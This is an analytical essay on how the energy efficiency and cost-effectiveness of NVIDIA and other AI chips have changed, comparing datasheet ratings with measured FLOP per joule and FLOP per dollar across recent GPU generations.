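To estimate how much energy a neural network uses for one prediction, Desislavov and colleagues needed a typical FLOP per joule for the year each network came out. In 2021, they listed NVIDIA's desktop and server GPUs from 2010 to 2021 and divided peak performance by TDP, a method they considered accurate enough for studying trends. They made an exception for tensor cores, because real networks gained much less speed from them than the ratings implied.

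To correct for this, they collected inference speeds that NVIDIA had published for a range of image and language networks. They averaged the speed-up from mixed precision, in which the tensor cores do 16-bit work and the chip uses 32 bits where necessary. Then they multiplied the chip's ordinary 32-bit rating by that speed-up. For image networks on the V100, the average speed-up was 2.27:

15.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 2.27 ÷ 300 W ≈ 119 × 10^9 FLOP per joule

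They measured the A100's speed-ups against the V100's 32-bit speed, since the A100 replaces FP32 with TF32 in this kind of work. The results, in billions of FLOP per joule, are far below the tensor ratings:

| Chip | Tensor FP16 rating ÷ TDP | Adjusted, image networks | Adjusted, language networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 417 | 119 | 138 |
| T4 | 929 | 312 | 365 |
| A100 | 780 | 131 | 183 |

(The T4 is a 70-watt card for inference, which helps explain why it does so well.)

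The V100's tensor rating is eight times its 32-bit rating, but the networks ran only 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast, because tensor cores speed up only matrix multiplication. If matrix multiplication takes 65% of a program's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole program becomes 1 ÷ (0.35 + 0.65 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.3 times faster. Doubling the speed of the tensor cores would then make the program only about 10% faster. The share of peak performance that a program reaches therefore tends to fall with each faster generation of tensor cores, unless the rest of the chip or the program also improves.

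The correction greatly changes the long-run rate. The next table compares the A100 with the GTX 580, the oldest card in the dataset, which has an efficiency of 6.5 billion FLOP per joule. The rates are rough because they are based on only these two chips.

| Figure used for the A100 | Gain, late 2010 to early 2020 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 rating | 7.5 times | 24% | 3.2 years |
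| Adjusted, image networks | 20 times | 38% | 2.2 years |
| Adjusted, language networks | 28 times | 43% | 2.0 years |
| Tensor FP16 rating | 120 times | 66% | 1.4 years |

Desislavov and colleagues fitted one line to the adjusted efficiency figures for image networks and another to those for language networks. To estimate energy per prediction, they divided the FLOP each network needs for one prediction by the fitted efficiency at its release date. Energy per prediction was still growing exponentially for the most accurate image classifiers, though more slowly than the number of operations. Across all image classifiers, it was almost flat. The adjustment affects absolute energy even more than the trend. EfficientNet-L2, which needs 1,040 billion FLOP per picture, would use 1.3 joules at the A100's tensor rating and 7.9 joules at the adjusted value.

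The adjustment still assumes that a chip reaches its full peak in 32-bit work and draws exactly its TDP, since the group had no power measurements. The averages also hide a lot of variation. On the V100, the speed-up ranged from 1.3 times for Transformer-XL to 3.8 times for BERT-Large, both language networks.

The jump in datasheet efficiency around 2017 may inflate the 16-bit trend for NVIDIA's data-center GPUs. Steady growth of 29% a year plus a tenfold jump reproduces the 55% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. If the jump made real networks only 2.5 times as efficient, the same calculation gives 39% a year, or a doubling time of 2.1 years instead of 1.6. That estimate is probably too low for today's large language models, because big matrix multiplications take up more of their running time than they did for the networks of 2021.

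### Measurements on recent chips

A large matrix multiplication is close to the best case for a tensor core. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, multiplied matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers on a B200, in an 8-bit format and with a power limit of 1,000 watts. They discarded the first second of each run so that the clock and power could settle. One such multiplication takes 2 × 8,192³, or 1.10 × 10^12, operations. The fastest version in NVIDIA's own software library used 0.4034 joules:

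1.10 × 10^12 FLOP ÷ 0.4034 J ≈ 2.7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule

The datasheet value is 4.5 × 10^12, so the chip achieved 61% of it. It was drawing its full TDP, so the whole shortfall was in speed, mainly because the clock was slow. The multiplication took 482,000 cycles in 0.40 milliseconds, or about 1.2 GHz, while the rating implies nearly 1.9 GHz. Idle tensor cores contributed little, since good software keeps them busy for about 95% of clock cycles on large multiplications.

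Liu's group then wrote a version that moves less data around the chip. It used 6% less energy. It also ran 5% faster, despite taking slightly more clock cycles, because the power saved allowed a higher clock speed. Achieved FLOP per joule therefore depends partly on the software, even for the same multiplication on the same chip.

Whole networks do much worse. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, ran image classifiers on servers with eight B200s or eight B300s and sampled the power of one GPU 20 times a second. For ViT-Large, a classifier built on the transformer design that language models also use, the B200 processed 5.11 images per joule and the B300 processed 5.68. The network has about 304 million parameters and divides an image into 197 pieces, so one image takes roughly 2 × 304 million × 197, or 120 billion, operations. Training takes about three times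 as many. From these counts and the measured speeds, the achieved efficiency at 16 bits follows:

| Chip and work | Share of peak | Share of TDP | FLOP per joule | Share of datasheet efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, inference | 26% | 97% | 0.61 × 10^12 | 27% |
| B300, inference | 32% | 95% | 0.68 × 10^12 | 33% |
| B200, training | 18% | 93% | 0.44 × 10^12 | 20% |
| B300, training | 21% | 92% | 0.47 × 10^12 | 23% |

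The chips drew nearly all their rated power while delivering a third of their rated speed or less. Low power draw doesn't mean high efficiency. The B300 drew only 36% of its TDP when running ConvNeXt-Base, an image network made of many small steps, but it processed just 2.9 images per joule, compared with 8.8 on the B200. Zand and colleagues think the B300 was waiting between steps or running poorly tuned software, but they couldn't tell which.

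### Changes from one generation to the next

Comparing generations requires the same work on both chips. The next table sets such comparisons against the change in 16-bit datasheet efficiency.

| Step | Work | Datasheet | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | Image networks, inference (TDP assumed) | +87% | +10% |
| V100 to A100 | Language networks, inference (TDP assumed) | +87% | +33% |
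| H200 to B200 | Training | +59% | +32% |
| B200 to B300 | ViT-Large, inference | −9% | +11% |
| B200 to B300 | ViT-Large, training | −9% | +7% |
| B200 to B300 | ResNet-50 (an image network), inference | −9% | −56% |

*Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) reports the 32% gain in energy efficiency from the H200 to the B200. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and it has the same 16-bit and power ratings. The B200 trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters 1.55 times as fast as the H200, although its peak is 2.27 times as high. If the 32% gain applies to that model, power draw rose by 17% while TDP rose by 43%. In the formula, the share of peak fell by 32% and the share of TDP by 18%, so their ratio fell by 17%.

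Two problems weaken this evidence. The paper lists a 16-bit speed of 1,515 TFLOP/s for the H200, above the chip's dense rating of 989 TFLOP/s, so something in its measurements or labels must be wrong. The gain for ViT-Large on the B300 is also uncertain, because B200s on a second cluster ran the same network 14% faster than the B200s in the table.

In the first two steps, achieved efficiency grew more slowly than datasheet efficiency. In the last step, it grew faster for one network and fell sharply for another. The ratio of achieved to datasheet efficiency may have drifted down since tensor cores arrived, but three steps, each measured differently, are not enough to estimate the rate.

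### Clocks that a chip can't hold

Every peak rating assumes a clock speed, which may not be the one a reader expects. According to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), the H100's 16-bit tensor rating assumes 1,830 MHz, although the chip's ordinary cores boost to 1,980 MHz. Calculating the tensor rating from the higher clock gives 1,070 TFLOP/s, which is 8% too high. NVIDIA hasn't published a tensor clock for the GB200, a module that pairs Blackwell GPUs with a CPU.

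Short tests overstate how fast a chip runs in sustained use. Liu and colleagues found that the B200's power could rise to about 1,100 watts for the first few hundred milliseconds of heavy work. During that time, its clock ran at about 1.4 GHz, still far below the speed assumed in its rating, and multiplications were 13% to 21% faster than in steady operation.

Older chips may have come closer to their datasheet efficiency. In a 64-bit test, an A100 multiplied matrices of random numbers at 18.6 TFLOP/s, against a rating of 19.5, while drawing close to its TDP. It therefore achieved about 95% of its datasheet efficiency, compared with 61% for the B200 at 8 bits. These formats are too different for a proper comparison, but if the share achieved in 16-bit multiplication had also fallen from 95% to 61%, measured efficiency would have grown by 16% a year from the A100 to the B200, rather than the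 30% calculated from their ratings.

### Power that depends on the data

The A100 result comes from *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), in which Bhalachandra and colleagues varied the values in the matrices being multiplied to see how they affected power. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites their finding that the chip reached 19.4 TFLOP/s when every value was the same, and was 4% slower and used 67% more power when the values were random. The identical values therefore gave about 1.7 times as many FLOP per joule.

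Circuits use energy mainly when bits flip between 0 and 1, and identical numbers cause few flips. Bhalachandra and colleagues found that the values matter less than how much they change from one row or column to the next. In a 2024 study, Gregersen and colleagues found that changing the input data could change an A100's power draw by almost 40% without affecting its speed. They had chosen a matrix size that kept the chip below its power limit. A chip at its limit has to slow down when each operation uses more energy.

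This is mainly a problem for anyone combining measurements from different studies into a trend, because a difference in test data could easily be mistaken for the improvement from one chip generation to the next.

### What makers mean by TDP

TDP has no single definition. Sun's group treated it as an average, and AMD publishes a "typical" figure, but on NVIDIA's recent data-center GPUs it is a limit that firmware enforces by lowering the clock and voltage. A chip that ran at a fixed clock would have needed a TDP high enough for the heaviest programs, so most programs probably drew well below it. If chips have moved from fixed clocks to enforced limits, they now draw a larger share of their TDP, and datasheets overstate how much efficiency has improved.

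A related problem is that a chip has a single TDP, even though its circuits can draw different amounts of power. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) compares two ways of multiplying 32-bit matrices on a GB200. One uses the chip's ordinary cores. The other uses its tensor cores to emulate 32-bit multiplication, replacing each 32-bit product with nine BF16 products. The B200's BF16 rating is 30 times its FP32 rating, which implies that emulation should be 30 ÷ 9, or 3.3, times as efficient. In the test, emulation was more than twice as fast but only about 40% more efficient for all but small matrices. The tensor cores must therefore have drawn at least roughly 40% more power than the ordinary cores.

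Some of the gap between 3.3 and 1.4 comes from the extra work of splitting and recombining numbers. The rest suggests that dividing by TDP understates the efficiency of ordinary cores, as it probably does for the H100. If so, a series that switches from ordinary cores to tensor cores in 2017 would exaggerate the jump, in addition to the effect Desislavov and colleagues corrected for.

### Memory limits

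A chip can't calculate faster than its memory supplies numbers. Each second, the H100 can perform 989 × 10^12 operations at 16 bits and read 3.35 × 10^12 bytes from memory, so a program has to perform about 295 operations per byte to keep the tensor cores fully used. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took over three years to double. At those rates, the operations needed per byte grow about sixteenfold in a decade.

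That should steadily lower the share of peak that chips reach, but at 16 bits the requirement has eased slightly. The B300 reads roughly 8 × 10^12 bytes a second, so it needs to perform about 280 operations per byte to reach its peak, slightly fewer than the H100. The problem is now in shorter formats. At 4 bits, the B300 performs six times as many operations per second as at 16 bits with the same bandwidth, but each byte holds only four times as many numbers.

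Memory traffic uses energy even when it doesn't slow anything down. In the default version of the multiplication that Liu's group tested, moving data used 17.9% of the B200's energy while the tensor cores kept working.

### The case for keeping peak ratings

Despite these problems, measurements can't replace datasheets, because no consistent set of measurements goes back to 2007. Even in 2021, Desislavov and colleagues found enough published speeds to adjust the figures for only three GPUs. The networks people test today didn't exist when the early chips were on sale, and chips from before 2016 have no 16-bit hardware to test. Peak ratings, however, come from the same simple calculation in 2007 as in 2025.

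Measurements on the same hardware also vary with the software. Zand and colleagues had two servers with identical B300s, and one took 2.1 times as long as the other to produce the first word of an answer with the same language model, because it ran a development version of the software. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports erratic 8-bit results on another new chip, the RTX 5080, and suggests that the cause may be how the software chose and scheduled its routines. A comparison of chips tested at launch therefore partly measures how quickly NVIDIA tunes its libraries.

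This is a good argument for using peak ratings over long periods, when even a large drift in the ratio of the two shares has little effect on the annual growth rate. If the ratio had halved gradually between 2007 and 2025, the growth that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for NVIDIA's top GPUs would fall from 55% to 50% a year, and the doubling time would rise from 1.57 to 1.72 years. The argument is much weaker for recent progress. If the ratio had halved between the A100 and the B200 alone, growth of 30% a year over those four years would fall to 10%.

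Another way to estimate the efficiency of recent chips is to model how a particular program responds to their specifications. *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026) did this for software that filters particle collisions in the LHCb experiment at CERN. The model estimates how much power the program would demand on each GPU and caps that estimate at the TDP. Its predictions of collisions processed per joule came within a few percent of the measured values for all ten NVIDIA GPUs tested, and it ranked the GPUs correctly. The model covers only one program and a few chip designs, so it can't replace a general trend. But it suggests that datasheets contain most of the information needed to predict measured efficiency, even if dividing peak FLOP/s by TDP is too crude a way to extract it.

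## FLOP per watt compared with FLOP per dollar

Electricity is only part of what computation costs, so several of the groups that track FLOP per watt also track FLOP per dollar, usually a chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its price. Both ratios have the same numerator, and dividing one by the other removes the performance:

(FLOP/s ÷ watts) ÷ (FLOP/s ÷ dollars) = dollars ÷ watts

FLOP per watt therefore grows faster than FLOP per dollar exactly when the price of chips per watt of rated power rises. Del Sozzo and colleagues' summary statistics imply a price of about $1,500 for NVIDIA's C870 in 2007 and $55,000 for the B300 in 2025. The C870 is rated at 170.9 watts and the B300 at 1,100 watts, so the price per watt rose from about $9 to about $50. Over those 18 years, 16-bit FLOP per watt rose about a thousandfold, while FLOP per dollar rose only about 180-fold.

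Electricity has become a smaller part of the total cost as a result. Suppose an owner runs each chip at its full TDP for four years and pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The C870 would use about $600 of electricity, or 40% of its purchase price. The B300 would use about $3,900, or 7%. These figures leave out cooling and the rest of the server. Del Sozzo and colleagues suggest that hardware purchases increasingly dominate the lifetime cost of computing, though they have not tested this directly. For an owner who can't get more electricity at any price, FLOP per watt still matters beyond its effect on the electricity bill.

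### Which ratio grew faster

The published pairs of estimates disagree about which ratio is ahead. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

| Chips and ratings | FLOP per dollar | FLOP per watt | Dollars per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning chips, 32-bit, Epoch AI's 2023 survey | 39% a year | 26% a year | −9% a year |
| General GPUs, 32-bit, same survey | 32% | 29% | −2% |
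| Leading chips, Epoch AI's 2024 estimates | 30% | 40% | +8% |
| All NVIDIA data-center GPUs, 16-bit | 41% | 55% | +10% |
| NVIDIA's top data-center GPUs, 16-bit | 37.5% | 55% | +13% |

In the 2023 survey, Epoch AI found that FLOP per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for machine learning chips, while FLOP per watt doubled every 3.0 years. Performance doubled every 2.3 years, which implies that inflation-adjusted prices fell by about 3% a year and TDP rose by about 7% a year. It is less certain than these estimates suggest that FLOP per dollar improved faster, because its 90% interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years overlaps the interval of 2.7 to 3.3 years for FLOP per watt.

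A year later the order was reversed, with energy efficiency improving faster than FLOP per dollar. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave the rate in its title for FLOP per dollar, and Epoch AI repeated it when it launched its hardware database. Epoch AI's figure for energy efficiency was 40% a year. That 40% can't be combined with the 36% a year that Rahman found for 16-bit performance. Dividing 1.36 by 1.40 would mean that TDP fell by 3% a year, but the TDP of leading chips has clearly risen. The two figures must describe different sets of chips or ratings.

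For NVIDIA's top data-center GPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that prices rose by 22.7% a year, much faster than TDP, which rose by 8.6%. Performance grew by 68.7%, so the gain per dollar was well below the 55% per watt:

per dollar: 1.687 ÷ 1.227 ≈ 1.375

dollars per watt: 1.227 ÷ 1.086 ≈ 1.13

The prices of these chips have risen steadily, and release date explains 97% of the variation in log price. The increase therefore began long before the current demand for AI chips. Across all the group's data-center GPUs, prices rose more slowly, by 14.8% a year, and TDP by 4.6%. As a result, performance per dollar improved slightly more slowly for top chips than for the whole range, although top chips' performance grew faster.

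The identity holds with any measure of performance in place of FLOP. Among the top GPUs, memory bandwidth per watt grew by 19.4% a year and bandwidth per dollar by only 5.6%. The ratio of the two annual growth factors is 1.13, the same as for 16-bit arithmetic. Buyers whose programs are limited by memory bandwidth have gained very little per dollar since 2007.

For whole installations, FLOP per watt and FLOP per dollar have improved at similar rates. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost and power needs of leading AI supercomputers both doubled every year. Colossus cost about $7 billion and needed about 300 MW, or about $23 per watt. That is lower than the figure for the B300, mainly because the 300 MW covers the whole facility.

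### Why the order reversed

Between the 2023 and 2024 estimates, Epoch AI changed the number format, the sample and the way it calculated prices. The number format can't have reversed the order by itself, because switching from 32-bit to 16-bit ratings multiplies a given chip's FLOP per watt and FLOP per dollar by the same factor. At 32 bits, NVIDIA's data-center GPUs improved by 45% a year per watt and 31% per dollar, nearly the same gap as at 16 bits.

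Changing the format can still matter indirectly, because it changes which chips have a rating. In a 2022 study of 470 GPUs, Epoch AI found that 32-bit performance doubled every 2.31 years and performance per dollar every 2.46 years, which implies that prices rose by about 2% a year. For the 91 GPUs with a 16-bit rating, performance doubled every 2.91 years and performance per dollar every 2.30 years, implying that prices fell by about 6% a year. The format doesn't affect a chip's price, so this difference comes from which chips are in the sample. With only 91 chips, it may be partly chance.

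Inflation is too small to explain the reversal. Epoch AI adjusted prices for inflation in its 2023 analysis, and it also does so when it compares leading hardware, using a producer price index for the data industry. Del Sozzo's group used nominal prices. With inflation of 2.5% a year, their estimate of growth in FLOP per dollar for all data-center GPUs would rise from 41% to about 44% a year, still far below the 55% for FLOP per watt. Inflation would have to average about 10% a year to make the two rates equal.

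The treatment of rental prices probably worked against the 2023 result. For chips with a release price, Epoch AI spread the price over two years of use:

FLOP per dollar = FLOP/s × 63 million seconds ÷ price

This assumption raises or lowers every chip's figure by the same factor, so it doesn't change the trend. For TPUs and other chips that could only be rented, Epoch AI took Google's cloud prices on a single day in July 2023 and assumed that 40% of the price was profit. If Google had cut the rent of its older chips by then, those chips would look cheaper than they were when new, and progress would look slower. In that case, using rental prices would have reduced FLOP per dollar's lead over FLOP per watt in 2023.

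Server prices have a similar effect on the estimates for leading hardware, where Epoch AI divides the cost of an eight-GPU NVIDIA server by eight to include the equipment that connects the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data gives a 2020 list price of $199,000 for an A100 server, or about $25,000 per GPU, and a 2023 estimate of about $34,000 per GPU for an H100 server. The H100 is 3.2 times as fast at 16 bits, so performance per dollar rose 2.3-fold at these prices. With the 2023 prices of the GPUs alone, about $12,000 for an A100 and $30,000 for an H100, the improvement is only 27%. Part of this difference arises because the A100 was near the end of its sales by 2023 and had probably become cheaper. Still, server prices seem to make progress per dollar look faster, so they don't help explain why FLOP per watt was ahead in 2024.

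The most likely remaining explanation is that the samples differ, particularly in how many consumer cards they contain. TDP grew at similar rates across the studies, by about 7% a year for the machine learning chips in the 2023 survey and 5% to 9% for NVIDIA's data-center GPUs. But prices fell slightly in the 2023 survey, which included gaming cards, and rose by 15% to 23% a year for data-center GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues also cite a study by Baily and colleagues that covered GPUs of every class, from laptops to data centers, and found that prices fell by about 1% a year.

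The 2023 survey's best chips also show how different the two markets are. A gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, had the best 32-bit performance per dollar, while a data-center card, NVIDIA's L40, was the most energy-efficient. The survey had power ratings for 43 chips, but its price trend covered only 33, so ten of the 43 may have been missing from that trend. Companies usually negotiate data-center chip prices in private, so the missing chips were probably mostly expensive ones. Leaving them out would make prices seem to rise more slowly.

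### Weighting chips by sales

In 2026, Epoch AI published a series measuring how much computing performance the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter. This gives more weight to chips that sell widely, whereas an ordinary trend line counts every chip equally. In constant 2025 dollars, performance per dollar grew 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years. In nominal dollars, growth was 45% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, still gives 49% as the current rate.

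For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total performance of the chips sold by the total amount spent on them:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

The result is an average of the chips' performance per dollar, weighted by spending. The series covers 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon (a Chinese chipmaker). The table shows the average for selected quarters, calculated from Epoch AI's spending data and scaled so that the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

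| Quarter | Share of spending on H100 and H200 | Share on GB200 and GB300 | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 48% | none | 0.92 |
| Spring 2024 | 70% | none | 0.98 |
| Late 2024 | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| Spring 2025 | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| Late 2025 | 1% | 79% | 2.32 |

(The GB200 and GB300 are NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in the version that it sells with its own CPUs.)

The 49% figure covers two periods with very different growth rates. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to the H100, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. A three-year series with one such switch is a weak basis for a forecast, because the estimated growth rate would be quite different if the series ended just before or just after a new generation.

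Export controls contributed to the flat period. In 2024, NVIDIA began selling the H20, a much slower version of the H100 that US rules allowed it to export to China. The H20 delivered about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100 and accounted for about a tenth of spending in mid-2024. Without it, performance per dollar would have grown by roughly 14% a year up to mid-2024. This part of the slowdown is therefore weak evidence of how fast hardware design was improving.

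Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations per second, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each. For most of the chips, this gives the same ranking as 16-bit ratings, but the GB300 gets a large bonus because its 4-bit performance is three times its 8-bit performance. According to NVIDIA, it performs 15 PFLOP/s at 4 bits and 5 PFLOP/s at 8 bits:

4-bit: 15 × 4 = 60 quadrillion bit-operations per second

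8-bit: 5 × 8 = 40 quadrillion bit-operations per second

Refitting the trend with the GB300's 8-bit value lowers growth from 49% to about 40% a year. So nearly a fifth of the measured growth rate depends on whether buyers can use the chip's extra 4-bit speed.

### Google's chips at cost

Google and Amazon design their own chips, and in the years the series covers they used them in their own data centers or rented them out. These chips have no sale price, so Epoch AI uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. For TPUs, Epoch AI estimates the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then adds Broadcom's profit:

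price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to produce costs Google $2,500. Epoch AI's median estimate of the price of a TPU v6e (Trillium) is $4,100. At that price, it delivers 3.3 times as much performance per dollar as a GB200.

Most of that advantage comes from NVIDIA's profit. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce and a v6e costs $1,600 to $1,900. Per dollar of production cost, the v6e performs only about 1.5 times as many bit-operations as the B200. A customer who rents a TPU also pays Google's margin, which the series leaves out.

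This raises the level of the series but seems to have little effect on its growth. A trend fitted only to the A100, H100, H200, H20, GB200 and GB300 shows growth of about 48% a year, almost the same as the full series. NVIDIA received most of the spending, so its chips dominate the average.

### Watts and dollars in recent generations

The table compares performance per watt with performance per dollar for NVIDIA's most recent generations, using prices from the sales data. It measures performance in bit-operations and uses power ratings of 400 watts for the A100, 700 for the H100, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300.

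| Step | Gain per dollar | Gain per watt |
|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100, prices of early 2023 | 27% | 81% |
| H100 to GB200, prices of late 2025 | 76% | 47% |
| GB200 to GB300, prices of late 2025 | 32% | 29% |

FLOP per watt improved much more than FLOP per dollar in the first step, when the H100 was new and in short supply, but less in the other two. FLOP per watt may therefore have led in Epoch AI's 2024 estimates partly because the H100 was then the newest major NVIDIA generation in wide use. From the A100 in early 2023 to the GB300 in late 2025, FLOP per dollar rose 3.7-fold and FLOP per watt rose 3.4-fold, which are roughly equal given how imprecise the prices are. The rise in FLOP per dollar includes a gain between the first two steps, when the H100 became cheaper.

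A longer comparison gives a similar result. Epoch AI compares the GB300 with NVIDIA's P100 from 2016. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. The factor of 200 matches the 250-watt card version of the P100, which performs about 19 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. NVIDIA gives a maximum of 1,400 watts for the GB300:

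power: 1,400 ÷ 250 = 5.6 times

performance per watt: 200 ÷ 5.6 ≈ 36 times

Price and power rose by almost the same factor, so the two ratios did too. Both gains are equivalent to about 49% a year over nine years. The number format changes both by the same factor:

| What counts as work | GB300 compared with P100 | Per dollar | Per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in each chip's shortest format | 790 times | about 140 times | about 140 times |
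| Bit-operations | 200 times | 37 times | 36 times |
| 16-bit operations | 130 times | 24 times | 23 times |

The two ratios improved by such similar amounts that adjusting for inflation changes which improved more. If general prices rose by 3% a year, the GB300 costs about 7.2 times as much as the P100 in nominal dollars, and the gain in bit-operations per dollar falls from 37-fold in inflation-adjusted dollars to about 28-fold in nominal dollars.

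The tie also depends on which figures are used for the newest chip. Epoch AI's price for the GB300 is about $43,000, or $31 per watt at 1,400 watts. Del Sozzo and colleagues use $55,000 and 1,100 watts for the B300, a different product with nearly the same GPU, which gives $50 per watt. With their figures, the price per watt would have risen by about 60% since the P100, even after inflation, and FLOP per watt would have improved much more than FLOP per dollar.

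### How reliable the prices are

Most of the largest customers for data-center GPUs negotiate their own deals, and NVIDIA usually announces no retail price. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the release price of such a chip more of a theoretical notion than a published number. They found prices for only 68 of their 102 GPUs and left the rest out of their per-dollar trends. The missing prices seem to have made little difference to the 16-bit trend. Dividing the performance growth of all 102 GPUs by the price growth of the 68 gives a 41.4% yearly increase in performance per dollar, and the trend fitted directly to the 68 gives 40.8%.

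Even for the best-known chips, reported prices vary widely. Epoch AI collected these figures from news reports, analysts and company statements:

| Chip | Price range that Epoch AI uses | Other reported prices |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $10,000 to $15,000 | $25,000 per GPU in a server at launch |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000 to $32,000 | $20,000 to $40,000 |
| GB200 | $33,000 to $42,000 | $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU in a rack |
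| GB300 | $38,000 to $49,000 | $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU in racks for Apple |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | $9,800 to $14,700 | $8,000 to $13,000 |

Some of the variation comes from what the price includes. By one estimate, a complete H100 server costs 38% more than its eight GPUs. The average price per chip is also uncertain. Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that NVIDIA had sold 4 million H100s and H200s for $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but Epoch AI's estimate of the revenue from these chips implies nearly $30,000 each.

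Profit margins add another kind of uncertainty, because a change in margin looks the same in the data as a change in technology. A B200 that costs $6,400 to produce would sell for $25,600 at a gross margin of 75% and for $32,000 at 80%, a 25% increase in price with no change in the chip.

These errors matter much more over short periods. If the last price in an 18-year comparison is 30% too high, annual growth in dollars per watt will be about 1.5 percentage points too high. Over three years, the same error adds about 9 points. The long rise in NVIDIA's prices is therefore fairly certain, but it is unclear which of the two ratios has grown faster since 2022.

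Power ratings also vary between sources, which give anywhere from 1,100 to 1,400 watts for the B300 and its close relatives, a range about as wide as Epoch AI's price range for the GB300. But a power rating applies to a particular version of a chip, so anyone can check it against the right datasheet, and it stays the same while the chip is on sale. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the H100's price fell from about $30,000 to $26,000 and its performance per inflation-adjusted dollar rose by 25%, while its 700-watt rating and peak performance did not change.
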